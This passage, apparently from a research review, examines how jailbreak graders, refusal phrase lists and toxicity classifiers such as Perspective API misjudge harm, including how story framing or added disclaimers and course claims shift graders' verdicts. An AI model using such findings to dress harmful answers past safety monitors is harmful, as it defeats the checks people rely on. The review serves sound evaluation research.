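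Bias is the scorer's average score minus the human average, so a positive value means the scorer overstates harm. Average error ignores the direction of each mistake. The rank correlation compares how the scorer and the labellers rank the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of string matching's specificity. They imply that the labellers gave about three quarters of the answers the lowest rating, and that string matching counted about 65% of those useless answers as successes, which is a specificity of about 0.35. The HarmBench grader's average score on the same answers was about 0.04.

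The moderation API made the opposite mistake and missed most of the harmful content. It flagged only about 2% of the useless answers, but its average error on answers with some harmful content was 0.76.

String matching's rank correlation was negative, so it tended to favour the jailbreaks that people found less useful. With only 17 jailbreaks, a correlation of this size could be due to chance, but it still gives no reason to trust a phrase list to identify the more dangerous ones. The StrongREJECT graders' correlations stayed above 0.84 when the team used Dolphin's answers instead or pooled the models.

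StrongREJECT had an advantage in this test because its designers wrote the labellers' instructions, and both the instructions and the grader define harm as usefulness to an attacker. String matching measures refusal instead, so part of its bias comes from this difference in definition. That does not excuse a paper that presents non-refusal as proof of dangerous help. The HarmBench grader, which another team developed, did nearly as well, so StrongREJECT's advantage cannot explain the whole gap between the newer graders and the older scorers.

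### Willingness and ability

Souly and colleagues suggest that many scorers overstated success because jailbreaks that weaken refusal also weaken the model's ability to answer. For instance, a request in an unusual encoding may get past the safety training but be hard for the model to understand. They tested this in two experiments designed so that refusal would play little part.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave Dolphin all 313 harmful requests under each of 37 jailbreaks. Dolphin readily answers harmful requests, so a lower StrongREJECT score should reflect lower ability. The researchers compared these scores with how often the same jailbreaks avoided refusals from three safety-trained models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B). The jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin.

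In the second experiment, Bowen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the same 37 jailbreaks applied. They report that GPT-4o answered 75% correctly without a jailbreak and that nearly all the jailbreaks lowered its accuracy. Every variant based on one text encoding brought accuracy below 15%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Again, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to reduce accuracy the most.

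Both comparisons have a weakness because the team measured refusal by string matching. A jailbreak that makes a model write gibberish will appear to weaken refusal, since gibberish contains no refusal phrases. Part of the link between weaker refusal and weaker ability may therefore come from the scoring method. The drop in MMLU accuracy does not depend on string matching, so there is good evidence that many jailbreaks damage ability, but less secure evidence that the jailbreaks that best overcome refusal do the most damage.

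Some jailbreaks still worked well, and the most effective ones used a second language model to rewrite the request. But most jailbreaks were weaker than their inventors claimed. Apart from two of the rewriting methods, the best jailbreak averaged only 0.37 on GPT-4o, and many with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on all three safety-trained models. The models were still easy to exploit, because an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o.

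### What follows for model size

Souly and colleagues do not report scoring error by model size, and their data could hardly support such a comparison because the labellers covered only four jailbreaks for GPT-4 and nine for Llama-2. Any link to size is therefore an inference from their findings. If smaller models more often attempt a request and fail, a scorer that counts attempts will overstate harm more for small models than for large ones.

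In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 60% of harmful requests, with an average quality of 0.2 on the StrongREJECT scale, and a larger model from the same family answers 40%, with an average quality of 0.8. The non-refusal rate falls with size, but the average usefulness over all requests, counting refusals as 0, rises from 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Even with a perfect refusal detector, a study that measured only refusals would conclude that the larger model is safer, although an attacker would get nearly three times as much help from it.

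The benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024) reports a real result that somewhat resembles this example. Its grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the user asked, so even a program with faulty code can count. The developers chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its ability. By this measure, they found no relation between size and attack success rate within six model families, over a range of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

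For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the developers used a different scorer that checked whether the protected text actually appeared in the answer. On these requests the attack success rate rose in the largest models, and the developers suggest that the smaller ones were incapable of reproducing the text. The comparison is imperfect because the requests differed as well as the scorer, but the trend was flat where the scorer counted mere attempts as successes.

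The better rule depends on the research question. Counting attempts suits a study of whether safety training remains effective as models grow, but a study of how much a model could help a criminal also needs to measure the quality of the help.

### How far the published rates fell

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the largest re-examination of published jailbreaks since StrongREJECT, supports StrongREJECT's main finding. Huang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that keyword detection was the most common scoring method. They selected 200 harmful questions from six existing datasets and revised most of them. For each question, they wrote a checklist of the facts and steps that a useful answer would contain. A checklist has 4.3 points on average, and an answer's score is the share of these points that a grader finds in it.

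One study tested ten jailbreaks on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the jailbreaks had reported success rates above 90% on earlier benchmarks. The highest average on the study's 180 main questions was 29%, for AutoDAN on two Llama models, and a jailbreak based on translation averaged less than 3%. Results also varied widely between models. One jailbreak scored 37% on GPT-4 Turbo and under 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

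Better scoring does not account for the whole drop from above 90% to about 30%. An answer that covers half of its checklist counts as a full success in an ordinary attack success rate, but as only half a success in the 30% figure. The questions and some of the models also differed from those in the original papers.

Huang and colleagues tested for false positives more directly by comparing scorers on the same answers. They used a language model to pick out five kinds of failed answer, then measured how often each scorer counted them as successes. A few of these answers contained some harmful information, so the percentages slightly overstate the error.

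| Kind of failed answer | Phrase list | HarmBench grader | StrongREJECT grader | GuidedBench grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request without answering it | 87.6% | 63.6% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
| Garbled text | 74.2% | 36.3% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| Misunderstands the request | 72.7% | 22.2% | 38.8% | 7.1% |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Agrees, then declines | 7.7% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 5.6% |

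The first two rows matter most for comparisons across sizes, because weak models seem more likely to produce such answers. Suppose 30% of a small model's harmless answers were garbled and none of a large model's were. At the error rates in the table, garbled text alone could lower specificity on the small model by up to 11 points for the HarmBench grader and up to about 3 points for the StrongREJECT grader. Either drop would make the small model look more dangerous than it is. Huang and colleagues did not break these error rates down by model size, so the size of the effect in a real model family is unknown.

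They also found that, for jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals, the phrase list's ranking was almost the reverse of GuidedBench's, while the graders' rankings broadly agreed with one another. This fits the negative correlation that Souly and colleagues found for string matching.

Two experts checked 700 answers by hand and agreed with each other on 93% of them. The main grading model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with one expert on 97% and with the other on 95%. The checklists also made scores depend less on the choice of grading model. The variance between three grading models was 0.008 with GuidedBench and 0.043 with the StrongREJECT instructions.

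Phrase lists sometimes give a lower success rate than a grader does. In the 2026 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a jailbreak that used persuasion succeeded on 92% of requests to Vicuna-7B by phrase list and 100% by the Qwen3 grader, presumably because some helpful answers contained a listed phrase. Phrase lists still inflated success rates overall, averaging 68% across eight jailbreaks and three models, compared with 27% by grader.

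In another experiment, they sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-chat 100 times without a jailbreak. The phrase list counted at least one success for every request, while the grader counted at least one for 50% of them. A researcher who informally checked the answers by hand put the figure at about 42%.

### Which graders agree best with people

By 2026, researchers had begun to test different jailbreak graders on the same answers. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six grading methods on two English datasets with human labels. Five rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same Qwen model for all five so that differences would come from the method. The sixth, the HarmBench grader, is its own trained model.

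A scoring method called JADES came first on both datasets. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and takes a weighted sum of the scores. On the first dataset, which has 400 answers from four models, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5% and HarmBench at 88.3%. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

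The second dataset has 330 non-refusal answers from GPT-4o mini, and people labelled 73 of them (22.1%) as successful jailbreaks. Accuracy can mislead here because a grader that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. The table gives sensitivity, specificity and the measured success rate, all reconstructed from Mu's published results.

| Grading method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate (true rate 22.1%) |
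|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 96% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 89% | 94% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 88% | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench missed 18 successful jailbreaks, a quarter of the total, but it also counted 30 failed attempts as successes, so its measured rate is only 4 points too high. Its error would be larger for a safer model. If the true rate were 5% and each method's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, JailbreakBench would report about 15% and JADES about 8%.

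JADES's team created the first dataset, so the team's definition of success may have shaped its labels. JADES also performed best on the other dataset, which a competing method's team created, and this makes its lead more credible.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found much larger differences on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. Three human annotators had labelled each answer, and the majority judged about 45% to be harmful. Gao's published figures imply that the HarmBench grader would give a success rate of 53% on these answers, while three small general-purpose models with written grading instructions would give 36%, 8% and 3%. The 3% figure came from a model with 3 billion parameters that identified only 6% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped. The result still shows that replacing a phrase list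 with a language model can turn an overestimate into a severe underestimate.

The comparisons also report different accuracy for the HarmBench grader. It matched human labels on 78.3% of answers in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 82.5% in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), 88.3% in Mu's first dataset and 90.1% in Gao's answers. The *JailbreakBench* figure is low partly because the test included 100 harmless examples from XSTest. The grader wrongly flagged many of them, which helped raise its false positive rate to 26.8%. The *HarmMetric Eval* and Gao figures both come from HarmBench's validation set, so they may differ because of how each team ran the grader or which answers it used.

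The direction of the grader's errors also varies between studies. It flagged too many answers in Gao's test and had almost no bias in the StrongREJECT study, but it missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers in Wan and colleagues' comparison, described earlier. A single accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will perform on a new set of models. Gao also cites *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a larger audit with 6,642 human labels, where graders became less accurate when the attacks, models or data changed.

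Some recent scoring systems are more likely to miss harm than to exaggerate it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three graders and checked them against human labels on 600 answers, including some from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If a model's true success rate were 50%, this system would report about 39%. Its overall agreement with human labels was 89%, close to StrongREJECT's figure on Mu's first dataset, but StrongREJECT slightly overestimated the success rate in Mu's second test.

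Other developers have designed scoring processes that separate refusal from usefulness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first checks for a refusal, then scores "legitimization" and "enablement" separately before applying a rule for the type of hazard. Its developers calibrated the scoring on 859 human-labelled answers from 12 AI systems, or about 72 per system. That may be enough to estimate overall accuracy, but it leaves few harmful answers per system for estimating sensitivity.

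Simple rules can still be more accurate than a grader when success has an exact definition. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and scores the results mostly by fixed rules. They rescored the same answers with a grader, and the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 attack categories. In those 22 categories, the rules were 72% accurate and the grader 89%, measured against the labels of a second language model, which had matched human labels on 93% of a 200-answer sample. The rules were more accurate than the grader in four categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces known text.

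Erez and colleagues also report that scoring uncertainty depended mainly on the type of attack and was much the same for the three models they attacked, which included one with 8 billion parameters and one with 111 billion. However, they calculated the uncertainty from one agreement rate per attack. If that rate pools the three models, the uncertainty would look the same for each of them even if the grader made more errors on some models than on others, and the result would not show that scoring is equally reliable across model sizes.

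*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety scoring for small language models, provides more direct evidence on size. Ambiguous labels were more common on low-quality or hard-to-interpret answers, which fits the idea that weak models are harder to score. But the correlation between a model's parameter count and its share of ambiguous labels was only −0.27 across 26 models, which could easily be chance. The share was also higher for older models and those without instruction training, so a comparison that mixes generations or training methods could mistake their effect on scoring for an effect of size.

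## What do toxicity classifiers measure as models grow?

Since at least 2020, researchers have compared language models of very different sizes using toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive a text sounds. Some studies found larger models more toxic, while others found them slightly less toxic or no different. Real differences between the models probably explain some of this disagreement, but the scoring may explain some of it too.

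Most of the evidence depends on one toxicity classifier, Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

### How Perspective API scores a text

Perspective scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1 and also scores attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained the classifier on human-rated comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions were looser than this definition because they allowed a toxic label for rudeness alone. The classifier receives no information about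 the speaker or the target.

Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, adjusting scores so that, for example, about 70% of comments scored 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, unlike any real collection of text.

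The objection matters most when toxicity is rare. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers are toxic, but the answers otherwise resemble the comments in Jigsaw's set. An answer that scores exactly 0.5 then has a 5% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has a 32% chance. A study of a mostly polite model could therefore count many harmless answers as toxic.

Perspective may also be less accurate on text written by models. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their judgments matched Perspective's on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They used the smallest GPT-2, which is about the same size as the small models in later size comparisons. They did not repeat the check on a larger model, so it is unclear whether accuracy improves as models write better.

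### Two summaries that rise with the number of samples

Gehman and colleagues also created RealToxicityPrompts, the test that most later studies adopted. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn equally from four ranges of Perspective scores and each split in half. A model receives the first half of a sentence as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. Perspective then scores each continuation.

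Two metrics summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's k continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt, so both rise with k even when the model stays the same.

If each continuation independently has a probability q of reaching 0.5, the toxicity probability is

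1 − (1 − q)^k.

The table below applies this formula to two invented models, with q = 2% for model A and q = 4% for model B. For simplicity, every toxic continuation scores 0.6 and every other continuation scores 0.1. The expected maximum is then 0.1 plus 0.5 times the toxicity probability.

| Continuations per prompt (k) | Toxicity probability, A | Toxicity probability, B | Expected maximum, A | Expected maximum, B |
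|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 18% | 34% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 40% | 64% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 87% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The gap between the models grows from 2 points to 24 as the number of samples, k, rises from 1 to 25, then shrinks as both models approach 100%. A size trend can therefore look steep or shallow depending on k. Scores also rise with k in real models. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity without a prompt was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

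Studies have used different numbers of continuations per prompt (k). HELM, a Stanford benchmark that covers many models, uses five. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses ten, each up to 512 tokens long. These results can't be plotted on the same curve as those from the original test.

The formula assumes that continuations of the same prompt are independent, which they usually aren't. One model might write something toxic in 10% of its continuations for every prompt, while another might always do so for 10% of prompts and never for the rest. Both produce toxic text 10% of the time, but over 25 continuations, the first has a toxicity probability of 93% and the second 10%.

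In the languages with the most available training text, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity score than Bloomz-560m, a much smaller open model (0.197 against 0.142). But GPT-3.5-Turbo was slightly less likely to produce at least one toxic answer in ten tries (26.4% against 27.2%). Training may have made its answers to the same prompt more alike, which can lower the chance of at least one toxic answer without changing the average toxicity. Researchers who compare model sizes therefore need to report both the average and the worst case.

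Even recent studies describe these measures inconsistently. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score, expressed as a percentage. This doesn't fit the paper's own figures, because one model has a probability of 98% and a maximum of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The reported probabilities look more like the share of outputs or prompts that score above a cutoff.

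### Size trends in older models

Gehman and colleagues made the first comparison of very different model sizes and found that size had almost no effect on measured toxicity. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger. Expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.75 for both, and on other prompts it was 0.51 for GPT-2 and 0.52 for GPT-3. GPT-1, which is about the same size as the smallest GPT-2, scored higher on both kinds of prompt. The researchers attribute this to its training data, a collection of books with a high level of toxicity.

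In 2021, DeepMind measured toxicity in its Gopher family of models, which ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. It sampled 25 continuations for each prompt in a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Larger models' continuations matched the toxicity of the prompt more closely, so toxicity on toxic prompts rose with model size, levelling off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size.

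Even when a classifier scores every output correctly, a large model that writes more toxic text when its prompts are toxic can look safer or more dangerous than a smaller one, depending on which prompts a study uses. Suppose a small model's toxicity score averages 0.25 on both mild and toxic prompts, while a large model's averages 0.10 on mild prompts and 0.50 on toxic ones. If a tenth of the prompts are toxic, the large model averages 0.14 overall and looks safer, but if half are toxic, it averages 0.30 and looks more dangerous.

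Without prompts, toxicity scores stayed flat as models grew, which is evidence that Perspective does not simply give higher scores to fluent writing. But the classifier could still have exaggerated the rise on toxic prompts. Many of these prompts contain swearing, and a model that continues a sentence well will often continue its swearing, which Perspective tends to score as toxic even when people find it harmless. A small model that drifts off the subject would avoid these false positives.

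DeepMind also gave the same models an introduction describing a respectful, polite chatbot. Toxicity then tended to fall slightly with size from 117 million parameters upward, except on the most toxic prompts. DeepMind suggested that larger models might take better account of the introduction. The direction of the trend therefore depended on what the models were asked to do, even within one model family and with one classifier.

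Jain and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, using the Pythia models, which share the same training data. They gave each model English prompts from web documents. Models with at least 1 billion parameters had higher average toxicity than the 70-million-parameter model, by at least 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small difference. Toxicity levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters, and the 2.8-billion and 12-billion-parameter models differed by 0.1 standard deviations or less.

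Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic language is a rare pattern that only a large enough model learns to reproduce. Another explanation is that the larger Pythia models, like the larger Gopher models, matched the toxicity of their prompts more closely. The benchmark took equal numbers of documents from four toxicity ranges, so a far larger share of its text is toxic than on the ordinary web. Across the base models in the study, prompt and continuation toxicity correlated at 0.65. Plotting each Pythia model's scores separately for mild and toxic prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

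Scoring errors on the smallest models could also explain part of the Pythia trend. A 70-million-parameter model often produces repetitive or broken text, while Perspective was trained on comments written by people. If Perspective fails to recognise garbled insults, its sensitivity will be lower for the smallest model, making that model look safer than it is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would help to corroborate their results, but did not collect any.

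Other comparisons in the same study showed no useful trend. Across all base models, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, so size explained about 0.02% of the variation. The correlation was statistically significant only because the study had so many continuations. Between 7 and 70 billion parameters, toxicity fell and then rose in Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, while it rose and then fell in Tulu 2, a family of retrained Llama 2 models. These differences were all below 0.15 standard deviations. The Pythia result supports the claim in the paper's abstract that toxicity increases with model size, but the results from the wider set of models do not.

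More recent results suggest that training after the base stage affects toxicity more than size does. In the 2026 tests by Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 98.8% on toxic prompts, compared with 62.8% for the version trained to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the probabilities were 20.3% and 2.6%. Both versions have the same number of parameters. A comparison between a small base model and a large chat model would therefore mostly measure the effect of chat training.

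### Longer answers

Longer answers can get lower toxicity scores. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) used 20 prompts to ask GPT-4 for insults and varied the requested length. Perspective scored the answers as follows.

| Requested length | Average length | Mean toxicity | Highest toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 words | 0.478 | 0.892 |
| 100 words | 74 words | 0.463 | 0.750 |
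| 500 words | 528 words | 0.382 | 0.674 |

They then repeated each short answer 25 times, which made it about as long as the longest answers. The repeated text scored slightly higher than the original, so they found no sign that length by itself lowers the score. Long answers more likely score lower because their insults are diluted. A 500-word answer usually surrounds its insults with other material, while repeating a short answer leaves the proportion of insults unchanged.

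Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 90 English words, as Talas and Hutchings found in *Hacker's Paradise*, a study of song lyrics on a cybercrime forum. They reported the fault to Google in 2023, the same year as the ChatGPT study, so it probably affected that study's results. If so, Perspective scored only about the first sixth of the longest answers, and the lower score would show that these answers opened more mildly, not that they were milder overall. The repetition test would also have been weaker than it seemed, because Perspective would have scored only the first four or five copies.

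The lyrics study also contains direct evidence of dilution. One post full of swearing scored 0.18 because its author began with a few calm lines about the song. Without those lines, it scored 0.63. The more harmless text Talas and Hutchings added before other lyrics, the further the scores fell, even while part of the lyrics was still within the 501 characters.

Whether a diluted score is wrong depends on what the study is measuring. A lower score is reasonable if the study measures how unpleasant the text is on average. If it measures whether the answer contains abuse, a long answer with one vicious sentence should score the same as that sentence alone.

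A different classifier could produce the opposite effect. Suppose a classifier scores each sentence separately, and an answer has one abusive sentence at 0.9 and nine others at 0.1. Averaging the scores gives 0.18, while taking the highest gives 0.9. When the highest score is used, adding sentences can never lower the result, and each added sentence could raise it through a false positive. If models write longer answers as they get larger, averaging would make them look safer, while taking the highest score would make them look more dangerous.

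Very short answers can also make a model look safe. Bloomz-560m had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared, but they suspected this was because its answers were short and of poor quality. The table compares it with Aya 101, an open multilingual model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The toxicity scores are for the languages with the most available text, while the lengths are overall averages.

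| Model | Average length in characters | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz-560m | 96 | 0.142 |
| Aya 101 | 209 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 524 | 0.197 |

Toxicity rises with length here, whereas it fell with length in the ChatGPT test. The three models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that length caused the difference in toxicity. But because toxicity can rise or fall with length, the correction for length can't be a fixed amount. The 20-token limit in RealToxicityPrompts largely avoids the problem by making answers similar in length, but we can learn little from such short answers about the long ones that people now get from chatbots.

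### Harmless text that scores as toxic

Because Perspective scores wording without context, it makes some predictable mistakes. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in its first year Perspective gave "I am a man" a score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, and that the service had improved greatly by 2020. Jigsaw itself reported that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later research collected by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective still too often flagged African-American English, text about LGBTQ people, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves.

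Profanity causes many false positives. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with ratings from study participants. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but participants rated low, 82% contained harmless profanity, as in "damn cultural colloquialisms". Jigsaw also has a severe toxicity score, which it defines as less sensitive to positive uses of curse words (definition reproduced in Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, 2022). Most studies of language models report only the ordinary toxicity score.

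Classifiers can also give high toxicity scores to text that quotes or discusses offensive language. In the ChatGPT study, only 13 of 52,002 answers to everyday requests scored above 0.5. Some were deliberate insults, but others answered questions about language, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid". Another answer, which scored high but below 0.5, responded to a request to find cyberbullying in a conversation, which is hard to do without repeating the abusive words. Perspective also flags counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful remarks, often by quoting them.

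These errors could change with model size. Given a bigoted prompt, a small model might change the subject and get a low toxicity score. A larger model might quote a slur from the prompt, explain why it is offensive and get a high score. The classifier would then rate the larger model as more toxic even though it gave the better answer.

Missed abuse could bias the trend in the other direction. Of the comments that participants found toxic but Perspective scored low, 39% attacked people's identity, often without rude words. If larger models express hostility in more polite language, Perspective's sensitivity will fall with model size. The net effect is unknown because no published result mentioned here includes Perspective's sensitivity and specificity at each size of a model family.

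Language is another source of uneven error. German answers to the insult prompts scored 0.602 on average, compared with 0.406 for English ones. After the researchers translated the answers into English, the gap nearly disappeared, with averages of 0.395 and 0.387. The translation may have softened some insults, and a gap remained on another set of prompts. Still, Hartmann and colleagues cite separate evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. If a small model tends to answer German prompts in English while a larger one answers in German, the language difference alone will make the larger one look more toxic.

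### Scores that change with the date

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores in different years. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 in the published version to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% decrease, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

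They also rescored the saved answers of 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic) because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Scores for models that HELM had added recently did not change because they were already up to date.

Developers often release their larger models later, so published scores for small and large models may come from different versions of a classifier. Suppose a researcher compares a small model's score from a 2020 paper with a large model's score from a 2023 paper. Because the later classifier usually gave lower scores, the large model would look safer even if both models had written identical text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one method for reducing toxicity only months after its publication,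 and the method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A change that large would obscure the size effects described above.

Scoring all the models' answers at the same time removes this difference. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish the answers, with the date they were scored, so that others can rescore them.

The prompts need new scores too. Many studies rescore only the continuations and keep the old division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Some prompts in the toxic group would no longer belong there, which lowers the group's apparent toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts.

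### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will operate until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. After that date, researchers will be unable to score new models with it or rescore old answers. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers against this fixed set, but they can't use it to extend the old size trends to new models.

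Some researchers were still using Perspective in 2026, including Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu. Others use open classifiers or safety graders such as Llama Guard. None of the main alternatives is a simple replacement:

| Scorer | Main difference from Perspective | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Anyone can download and keep a version | Trained on Jigsaw's data; scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
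| OpenAI's moderation service | Sorts content into 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma | Researchers can write the definition of harm into the prompt | Results depend on that wording, which studies may not record |

Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with the original Llama Guard on English answers and found a high correlation of 0.78, which still leaves about 40% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. Perspective was better at detecting open insults and hate speech, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe answers. If a study scored its older, smaller models with Perspective and its newer, larger ones with Llama Guard, differences in their scores could therefore come from the change of scorer as well as from model size.

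Changing the scorer also matters because some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. A model trained on the filtered data learns to avoid what Perspective flags, including harmless text, but may still learn the abuse that Perspective misses. Perspective will then give the model a good score. If a developer filtered the data for its larger models more strictly, toxicity could fall with model size when measured by Perspective but stay flat when measured by a scorer that makes different errors.

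## Do graders respond to style and length instead of content?

A grader receives the request as well as the answer, so it could ignore wording that causes errors in phrase lists and toxicity classifiers. Researchers test whether graders do so by changing how an answer is presented but not what it says. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In these tests, some graders changed almost none of their verdicts, while others changed most of them. A grader that is sensitive to presentation can distort comparisons across model sizes if small and large models write in different styles.

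### The same answer in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labeled answers from the JailbreakBench benchmark, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were. Four trained graders then scored every version.

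The story versions caused the largest errors. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that each grader would report as harmful if the true share were 50%, calculated from the error rates.

| Grader | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Harmless answers flagged, original → story | Measured harmful rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
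| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |

The HarmBench grader missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. Its measured rate fell by 16 points although the content was the same. Llama Guard 3's rate rose slightly. All four graders were a little more accurate on bulleted lists, but with 50 answers in each class, a change of 2 points is a single answer and could easily be chance.

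*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that verdicts can be unstable even when agreement between versions of an answer looks high. GPT-4o-mini wrote 300 answers to requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring, then reworded each answer in ten ways that varied its tone, confidence, order and length. Six graders scored the versions for safety.

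As a grader, GPT-4o-mini gave two versions of an answer the same verdict 98.9% of the time, but mainly because it called nearly everything safe. Its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was only 0.13. This implies that when it called one version unsafe, it called another version unsafe only about one time in seven. A study of rare harm depends on those few unsafe verdicts. But some of the rewording may have changed how safe the advice was, because a confident recommendation to hire someone differs from a cautious one. The study had no human labels to check whether it did.

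### Harmless text around an unchanged answer

Rewriting an answer to change its style may also alter its content, and adding text around the answer avoids this problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed text, which they call wrappers, before or after 600 answers from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful and half refusals. Five of the nine wrappers changed only the tone, for example by adding a disclaimer or a moral warning. The other four also added a claim, such as that the material was for a university course. The researchers scored the results with a list of refusal phrases and seven graders.

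Zhou and colleagues counted how often a wrapper changed a correct verdict. A grader can give different verdicts on identical text, so they also measured how often this happened for most of the graders and treated it as background noise.

Tone alone had little effect on most graders. The tone-only wrappers changed an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other grader's. But one of these wrappers, a passage of ethical reflection, changed 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful answers.

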